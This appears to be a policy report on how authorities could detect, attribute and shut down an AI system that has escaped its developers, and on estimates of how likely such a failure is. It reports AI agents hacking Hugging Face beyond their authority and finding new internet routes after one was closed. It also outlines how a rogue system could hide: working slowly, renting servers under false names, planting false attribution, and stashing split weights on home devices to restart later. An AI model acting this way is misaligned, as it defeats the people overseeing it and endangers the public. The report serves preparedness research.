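An investigation could hardly have stopped the attack in time. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports, citing people familiar with the case, that even a talented hacker would have needed a couple of weeks. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Police who wait two days for a warrant can help find out who was responsible, but the victim has to stop an attack that fast on its own.

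The authorities could have had more than six weeks' warning if they had known what OpenAI knew in late May, and the company has acknowledged that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But even an official told in May might not have known what to do. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection relies on labs' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking.

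Hugging Face saw tens of thousands of automated actions, but a more capable system could make itself much harder to notice by working slowly, renting servers under a false name and avoiding companies that watch their networks closely. The authorities might then learn about it only after it had done something visible, and they would still have to work out that an AI system was the cause.

### Attribution and the November outages

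A series of failures in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to stop such a system. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours the next day, and that airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights. On 16 November, United Airlines had a system failure and customers of several large banks reported outages.

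That day Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said on Fox News that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack, and he called the incidents unrelated, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). He then passed on a theory from somebody in the technology industry, who blamed "SI" (superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI). On this theory, AI programs that write and repair code were making changes faster than older systems could handle.

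There is little evidence that the outages were linked to AI. An old router appears to have caused the grounding of flights, and a software fault appears to have caused the trouble at JPMorgan Chase. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, notes that Mullin contradicted the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, who had blamed a contractor. Even if Mullin's source was right, the outages would not have been a loss of control in the sense relevant to premise 4, since the companies could have removed the coding tools. But for several days the government could not give a consistent account of a failure in its own air traffic system.

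Mullin was confident that there had been no attack largely because there was no suspicious network traffic. A lack of traces is much weaker evidence against an attack by a system that is good at hiding than against one by an ordinary hacker. If officials start with a 10% suspicion that an outage was an attack and then find no traces, the chance of an attack falls to about 1% if the attacker would leave visible traces 90% of the time. If the attacker would leave traces only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

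Officials also need to know whose system it is. In July, the answer came from files that OpenAI's staff found. If a copy were running on stolen servers, there might be no lab with matching records. The copy could also leave false clues pointing to a foreign government.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested what American officials would do in such a case. Each run lasted two hours and was designed for 10 to 16 players, who took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had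 spread through computers worldwide and were taking over factories.

The players found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI system had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the system spread further. It would be very difficult to mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation. Players in every run wanted to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis.

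They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military networks, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. This is a sensible approach when identifying the culprit is slow, because these steps can begin before then.

In all four runs, the players tried to shut down infected machines and rated the government's ability to do so as poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which ones they could safely unplug or how much harm a shutdown would do. Private companies owned most of the machines, and some of the manufacturers were abroad. Some players thought the off switches would have to be built into the hardware, since an attacker might control the software. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that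 officials would need to organise a response.

An exercise like this is good at showing what people would need and don't have, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would succeed, because nobody had to disconnect anything. RAND also wrote the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario, so the exercise could not test how likely that was. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former officials filled the other 17. Engineers from cloud and telephone companies, who would do much of the disconnecting, might have known of options that the players did not.

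### Criminal law and intent

The police have the most power when investigating a crime, and it isn't clear that an AI agent's break-in is one. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not use the Act as it stands to bring charges in such cases.

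Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called the attacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. He said the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, but he did not want to punish people who lawfully make something that a criminal then alters. The July case fits neither description, because OpenAI made its model lawfully and no criminal altered it. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

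Some lawyers think the labs' defence is getting weaker. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had made disclosures similar to OpenAI's. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, says the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Still, the Act's wording seems to require something closer to knowing that an agent is breaking into a particular computer today, not just that agents sometimes break into computers.

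The law professor Paul Ohm argued at a Senate hearing that the reports on the July incident would read like a confession if they said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent". American courts can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do on its behalf, but they have not settled whether this also applies to what an AI agent does.

These questions matter more for punishing a system's maker than for stopping the system. Investigators who see a break-in can usually ask for a warrant before they know whether any person intended it. A cloud company doesn't have to wait for a court before disconnecting a customer who breaks its terms, just as Hugging Face locked the agents out on its own. Liability is more relevant to premise 3, since a lab that expects to pay for the damage has a stronger reason to prevent it.

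A more capable system could make law enforcement harder by operating across borders. If it rented computers in ten countries, investigators would need help from ten governments, and some might refuse or take months. Intelligence agencies could break into the machines instead, but a host government that discovered this might treat it as an attack.

### Powers to order a shutdown

The United States has no general law that lets an official order a lab to switch off a dangerous AI system. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them. The Homeland Security secretary could order developers to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

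According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the secretary could act after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a model. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine could be almost 15 times its daily revenue from the model. For a lab earning $40 billion a year, it would be about 18% of daily revenue, which would hurt, but the lab could pay it for a while.

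The bill's two sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. In an interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) two weeks later, Lieu said Congress needed to pass it that year. If it passes, the Homeland Security secretary will decide whether an AI system has caused a disaster. Mullin held that post when he speculated about the November outages. An order based on a theory like the one he repeated could shut down services that had nothing to do with the problem.

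The US government can use existing laws to restrict access to an AI model, at least when the company complies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. But blocking customers' access to a model is different from stopping the copies that a lab runs for itself.

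The laws of California and New York would mostly help the authorities find out about a problem. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 24 hours for the most urgent ones (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Both laws also require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. But a lab can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible for the attack, so even a one-hour deadline would not have alerted anyone while it was happening.

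The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI recognises loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks. It asks companies to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. But it asks for a safety framework before a company puts a model on the market, and the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn does little about models that were never put on the market.

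China has gone furthest in treating AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents with generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and apply the four phases China uses for other emergencies:

- prevention and preparedness
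- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues find that most of China's current AI rules target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development are still underdeveloped. Compulsory pre-release checks apply to services for the public.

These laws share a gap in how they cover systems used only inside a lab. Of the measures described here, SB 53 addresses such systems most directly. It requires developers to assess the risks of internal use, but gives no official the power to stop a system. Tom's Hardware describes the Kill Switch Act as applying when a "deployed" model causes catastrophic harm. If that excludes internal use, the bill would not have covered the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, although lawmakers cite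 that attack as a reason to pass the bill.

An order to a lab works only on machines the lab controls. Once a copy of the system is running elsewhere, the authorities have to find the computer and then get its owner's cooperation.

### Finding the computers and switching them off

Governments have an advantage here because a large model runs well only on specialised chips, and most of these are in data centres with known owners, large electricity bills and staff who can disconnect the machines. Cloud companies can search their own machines for unexplained activity and suspend suspicious accounts. A government can order them to do so, and send police to the data centre if they refuse. Governments could improve their chances by keeping records of who owns advanced chips, tracking shipments and requiring chips to report their location.

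A capable system could respond by spreading its copies across many accounts and moving them whenever a search came close. The contest would then depend on two rates. Suppose the authorities remove a share *f* of the copies each week, and the survivors then grow by a share *g*. The total falls only if

(1 − *f*)(1 + *g*) < 1.

If the surviving copies double every week, the weekly growth rate *g* is 1, and the authorities must remove more than half of the copies each week to reduce their number. If they remove only 40%, 1,000 copies become 1,200 after a week and about 2,070 after four. But if a shortage of chips limits growth to 10% a week, removing 10% is enough. Making computing power harder to steal could therefore help as much as searching faster.

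If searching failed, officials might consider measures that did not require knowing where the copies were. In 2025, Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, examined three such measures that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and worldwide. They were an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools.

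A nuclear weapon exploded high above the earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes a 1962 test in which the United States set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. Only about 3% of the earth's surface is in direct line of sight from that height, so reaching data centres on several continents would take several explosions. The pulses would also damage hospitals, water pumps and telephones. Another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

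Shutting down the internet may not be possible. It could be attempted without explosives, for example by interfering with the protocols through which separate networks exchange traffic, but the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that some parts would probably stay connected. Disconnected parts would still contain working copies of the system, which could keep running in any data centre that had power.

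Vermeer's third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. One version is a "hunter/killer" that searches for copies of the rogue system and destroys them. Another, which he calls digital vermin, would multiply quickly and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, though he is unsure that it could compete. Ross Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. A government that released one would therefore risk losing control of it too.

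Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises Vermeer's study as finding that none of the three options is reliable. That is a good reason not to count on a last resort, but it doesn't rule out other measures. Vermeer deliberately left out local and non-technical ones, such as cutting off particular data centres, which a government would try first.

### Making sure that no copy remains

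A model that isn't running is a file that uses no computing power and sends no messages, so it lacks the signs that reveal an active copy. Investigators could search cloud storage for a known set of weights, but encrypting the file or splitting it up would defeat a simple search.

The authorities would also be unlikely to find every copy of the system if there were many. If there are 1,000 copies and the authorities have a 99% chance of finding each one, they will miss about ten on average, and the chance of finding them all is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need to reduce the chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 20,000.

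Gruetzemacher describes how a system might exploit this. Before anyone contains it, the system hides pieces of its weights on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the pieces and restarts the system. He acknowledges that a model spread across home devices would run very slowly. Getting into so many devices would also take skill and planning. But slowness might not matter to a system that needed only to survive until it could reach better machines.

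This makes it hard to know when to end an emergency. If officials restore the networks before dealing with the remaining copies, they may have to start over. Gruetzemacher says the surest method would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected networks and computers, but he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage was close to existential.

Defenders rarely remove every copy of ordinary malicious software. They fix the flaw it uses to spread, and the remaining copies become harmless. This could also work against an AI system that depended on one flaw. But the agents in July found new ways to the internet after OpenAI had closed an old one, so fixing a single flaw would probably not be enough.

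### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher's framework distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Governments need a plan for responding to the first kind, but they can only try to prevent the second, because no response will help once it happens.

He divides the extremely damaging cases into accidents and adversarial incidents. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. He recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers, which disconnect the systems automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. In an adversarial incident, the system works against the people trying to stop it. He therefore recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, which officials authorise one by one and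 keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt.

| Class | What the authorities restrict | Against a system that resists | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular machines | Automatic kill switches and checkpoints where people must approve actions |
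| 1 | Several data centres, networks or groups of robots | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power | Emergency orders from regulators and separation of national networks |
| 2 | Power supply and other critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

He suggests that officials use a class of response when the expected damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would do. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, D the damage it would cause, *s* the chance that a shutdown would prevent this and C the cost of the shutdown. Acting is then worthwhile when

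*p* × *s* × D > C.

If a shutdown costs $10 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing $200 billion in damage, officials should act once they think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If hospitals and banks had backups that reduced the cost to $2 billion, that threshold would fall to 2%. Preparing for a shutdown therefore lets a government act earlier, on weaker evidence. This matters when a system is good at hiding, because strong evidence may come too late.

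The framework has large gaps, which Gruetzemacher mostly acknowledges. It leaves out detection and verification, where the response in July was weakest, and international coordination, which the players in RAND's exercise considered vital. It also requires officials to know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. That would have been hard to tell in July, when hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had planned.

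### Hardening, defensive AI and the case for optimism

The optimistic case, in Gruetzemacher's words, is that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system". Such a system depends on electricity, chips and network connections, all of which people can physically control. However intelligent it is, software can't run on a machine that has no power, or guess a long random encryption key by trial and error.

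With such limits, governments can stop some systems that would otherwise be impossible to stop, though doing so would still be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots with hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive an encrypted authorisation from a computer under human control. Power stations should have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network, and two people should have to be present to restart a station.

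A system would then have to rely more on deceiving people, which is less likely to work and gives them a chance to raise the alarm. He thinks this would also deter a system from trying to take control. In the shutdown inequality, hardening raises *c*, the cost of resisting. But a system that expected its developers to replace it soon would have little to lose and might try anyway.

Hardening has to happen before a crisis, and somebody has to pay for it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for treating resilience as a core part of national AI strategy. Resilience is easier to justify than a measure that is useful only against rogue AI, because backups for power, food and medical supplies would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

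Defenders have AI too. Participants in work the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published in January expected AI to strengthen defence by finding and fixing software flaws, but also to make impersonation and other attacks on people's trust more effective. Defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own systems openly and repair them before an attack. In July, Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion.

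Finding software flaws faster helps only up to a point, because people still have to install the repairs. If it takes 20 days to find a flaw and 30 days for everyone to install the repair, the flaw is open for 50 days. AI that finds it in one day cuts this to 31, and cutting it much further would require organisations to install repairs faster. Labs also have the strongest models first, so an agency might have to ask the lab that lost control of a system for the tools to find it. Players in RAND's exercise realised this when they suggested partnerships with the labs.

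Physical force is governments' most dependable advantage, but they can use it easily only against a system whose location they know. Police can enter a data centre within hours. If a system had spread to thousands of companies' computers, governments would have to choose between a long search and a shutdown that would harm everybody who relies on those computers.

The authorities would have their best chance of stopping an escaped system early on. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but has not yet built up spare copies and still depends on a few machines that investigators can identify. Disconnecting those machines might end the incident with little disruption. But the lab may be the only organisation that could know anything was wrong during that window, so governments' ability to stop the system depends heavily on how quickly the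 lab notices the escape and tells them.

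## How likely such a failure is

Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in the way the four premises describe, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. Every probability in this debate is a personal judgement, and estimates for this and related events range from well under 1% to 75% or more. Considering each premise separately still requires judgement, but it helps show where people disagree.

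### From four premises to one number

The premises mostly say what *could* happen, while a forecast has to be about what will happen by some date. A forecaster therefore picks a date, say 2040, and answers four questions, each time assuming that the answer to all the earlier ones is yes:

1. Will a lab have built a system that outcompetes the strongest institutions? The evidence on capability is in "What it would take for an AI system to outcompete an institution".
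2. Will that system pursue something its developers do not want? The evidence on motive, in "Why a capable system might act against its developers' wishes", comes from weaker models.
3. Will the lab fail to prevent this, or to notice it in time? The methods in "How labs try to keep control, and where the methods weaken" would now face a system that can hide from a security agency.
4. Will outside institutions be unable to restore control at a bearable cost? The evidence is in "Whether police, regulators and governments could stop such a system", and the forecaster has to assume that the lab has already failed.

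Multiplying the four answers gives the probability that all the premises hold. The three sets of answers below are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column varies one premise at a time from its low value to its high value, keeping the others at their middle values.

| Premise | Low set | Middle set | High set | Result if only this premise changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2% to 9% |
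| 2. Unwanted aims | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2% to 9.6% |
| 3. Failure of the lab's methods | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3% to 10.5% |
| 4. Failure of the outside response | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.6% to 9.6% |
| All four | 0.12% | 6% | 40% | |

The high result is 336 times the low one. Moderate doubt about four premises in a row is enough to bring the risk down to about 1 in 800, so nobody using the low set has to be certain that any premise is false.

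The estimate for unwanted aims changes the result most, by a factor of eight, because the three sets of estimates differ most there. Halving the estimate for any premise halves the result, so the premise that matters most is the one a reader is least sure of. For many readers that will be motive, because findings from tests of it vary so much when the instructions change.

### Carlsmith's estimate

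The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

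| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
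| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Others adopted his method of splitting the argument into premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organised its evidence around claims closely related to his.

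The catastrophe at the end of Carlsmith's argument is much worse than the loss of control in the four-premise argument, which could end with people back in charge after ruinous losses. His fourth step is a closer match, since people might still contain a trillion-dollar failure. On his original figures, such a failure was nearly three times as likely as the catastrophe.

He acknowledged that the numbers were rough. When he used low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

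### Why the chain may be wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises gives too low an answer if the forecaster forgets that the premises share causes. Suppose hiding is equally likely to be easy or hard for AI systems. If it is easy, the premises about capability, the lab's methods and the outside response each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers them separately will give each one 50% and arrive at 12.5% for all three. The correct answer is 36.5%, the average of the 72.9% chance that all three are true if hiding is easy and the 0.1% chance if it is hard. Using conditional probabilities solves this in principle, but Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true.

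The number of premises also affects the estimate. Many people are reluctant to put any premise above 90%, and under that limit a chain of four can't exceed 66% and a chain of ten can't exceed 35%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith redid his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that this proved little because he was by then used to thinking in six. He also points out that using very few premises can skew the estimate the other way by hiding steps that all have to go wrong.

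Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises also covers only one route to loss of control. People could come to depend on systems they no longer supervise, a system with no unwanted aim could malfunction, or somebody could release a dangerous system on purpose. The four-premise figure is therefore a minimum for the probability of losing control by any route.

Vague premises can instead make the figure too high. A reader might give premise 1 a probability of 0.9 because models already outperform experts at some hacking tasks, and then answer premise 4 as if the system could evade the FBI for a year. Each answer is reasonable for one meaning of "outcompete", but multiplying them assumes a 0.9 probability of a system that can evade the FBI, which success at some hacking tasks doesn't establish.

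The chain also barely accounts for people learning from smaller failures. Carlsmith expects AI systems to cause increasingly severe harm, some of which people will contain, and each case could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. He notes that accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. If two serious warnings each halved the chance that a lab's methods fail, the probability of premise 3 in the middle set would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the total from 6% to 1.5%.

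He gives reasons why correction might not happen. Capabilities could grow too fast for anyone to respond, or safer methods could be so burdensome that careful developers fall behind. Some systems might also delay a treacherous turn until years after release. The possibility of correction is a good reason to lower an estimate based on the labs' present defences, but how much to lower it depends on whether the warnings come early and whether companies act on them.

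### What surveys of experts asked

Most surveys ask about catastrophe in general. The survey closest to the question here, in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), asked 111 national security practitioners and other experts how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. Of these respondents, 87% had worked for the US government. The median answer was 33%, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

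The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes the scenario as one with no way to regain control. This is stricter than premise 4, which also covers cases where regaining control would bring ruinous losses. Yet only 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as killing at least 10 million people. Many respondents therefore either thought that people could permanently lose control without nearly that many deaths, or understood "outside human control" more loosely than the press release suggests.

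The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. But the survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the answers do not reflect the year's most alarming case.

AI researchers have mostly estimated the likelihood of outcomes worse than loss of control itself, such as human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was about 5%, according to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Although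 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These estimates exclude any loss of control that humanity survives in reasonable shape.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, but their estimates did not move much closer together.

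In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI remains no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The question covers misuse as well as loss of control. The fivefold difference between the two scenarios suggests that the risk depends heavily on capability, the subject of premise 1.

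The same panel thought a smaller disaster was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An extremely damaging loss of control would fall between this event and the death of a tenth of humanity in severity, so the panel's answers allow a very wide range of probabilities for it.

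RAND has also consulted experts, but its study reports no probability of loss of control. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and they became more doubtful over time that the measures were feasible. They considered voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and compulsory audits among the least promising. This is mild evidence that new laws would not make premises 3 and 4 of the chain much less likely.

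The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is, and surveys show the same disagreement. Averaging the survey results would hide that disagreement, and the average would have no clear meaning because the groups answered different questions.

### Anthropic's two judgements

In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which discussed the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* reports that he worried a similar swarm might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and hold it with a "persistent botnet". He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions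 of dollars.

The two statements are compatible because the rating concerns one model used with Anthropic's safeguards, while the warning concerns future systems from any developer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO issues biggest AI warning yet* reports that Amodei had in mind a swarm with greater abilities than the one in July and "a similar level of misalignment". He described what such a swarm could do if one existed, but gave no probability that one would.

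Low risks from individual models can add up. Suppose labs release 20 models in a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious loss of control. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one such event is about 18%. A company could therefore honestly call each release low-risk while its chief executive worried about the industry. But a reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

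Amodei made this kind of conditional judgement in a January 2026 essay that returned to his "country of geniuses". If this country chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", according to Fortune (2026). That implies a high probability for the later premises in the chain, given capability and motive. It can't be compared with Carlsmith's total, which accounts for the chance that no such system ever wants to take over.

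Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has worked at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the unconditional chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate for extinction alone is more than 25 times the median superforecaster's estimate from 2022, and it covers a much shorter period.

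Anthropic has an interest in both of its judgements. A low rating helps it sell the model, and a dramatic warning makes its products sound powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that critics dismissed earlier warnings as hype. Amodei also asked the US government to consider antitrust waivers so that American AI companies could set safety standards together, which might benefit the companies already ahead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* points out that he wants to slow development without stopping it, and to keep democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible.

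Self-interest doesn't explain the whole warning well, though. A company that mainly wanted sales would have little reason to tell governments that its industry is moving too fast, or to offer outside evaluators a desk in its offices. Employees who have quit say similar things. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team that month, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". The people with the best access to unreleased models also have the most money at stake, so their judgements deserve attention, but somebody else needs to check them.

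### The case for a low figure

Security specialists were divided over Amodei's warning, and several gave reasons to doubt it. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because it consists of many different networks and technologies and no single method would work on all of them. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

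Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that an AI swarm's need for a model and a great deal of computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to keep going. If a swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off, and if it uses a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the chips.

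Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He argued that anyone can invent a disaster if they don't have to show each step that would lead to it. Sabin adds that the agents in July had their safety classifiers off.

These objections are strong against a literal takeover of the internet but weaker against premise 4, which requires only a system that people can't stop without unacceptable losses. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global effects. The constraint Lee describes would hold an escaped system that had to pay for its computing, but one that stole computing power might evade it until the owners noticed. The commercial provider's control is also less reassuring when the provider is the lab that has lost track of its own agents.

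Sceptics doubt the earlier premises for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep capable systems from gaining power, Thorstad doubts that many agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity, and LeCun expects designers to correct problems as they appear. Carlsmith, who is not a sceptic, gave a 60% chance that his premise about the difficulty of building safe systems was false. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might work well, and that ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. A company would also have strong reasons not to use a system that might cause it enormous losses.

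None of these people has endorsed the low set of numbers, but a reader who found all of them fairly persuasive could arrive at something like it. Their arguments are mostly independent, so together they could support a figure near zero even if no single argument is certain. Carlsmith adds a more general doubt about his own scenario, which is very specific. He suspects that visions of the future like it are usually wrong. He also notes that he mostly discusses it with people who already worry about it.

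### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasts about AI have a poor record, with errors in both directions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and AI specialists about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two labs did so in July 2025. But in 2023, when Grace and colleagues repeated questions from 2016 about 18 milestones, respondents expected 15 of them to arrive later than the 2016 group had.

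Small changes in wording can also affect forecasts more than expertise does. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said 17 years on average, while the answers of those asked for the probability by given years implied 34. A nearly equivalent question, about every *occupation* instead of every task, produced a date of 2116 instead of 2047. Since wording can move an answer by 69 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of the risk of disaster should not be given much weight.

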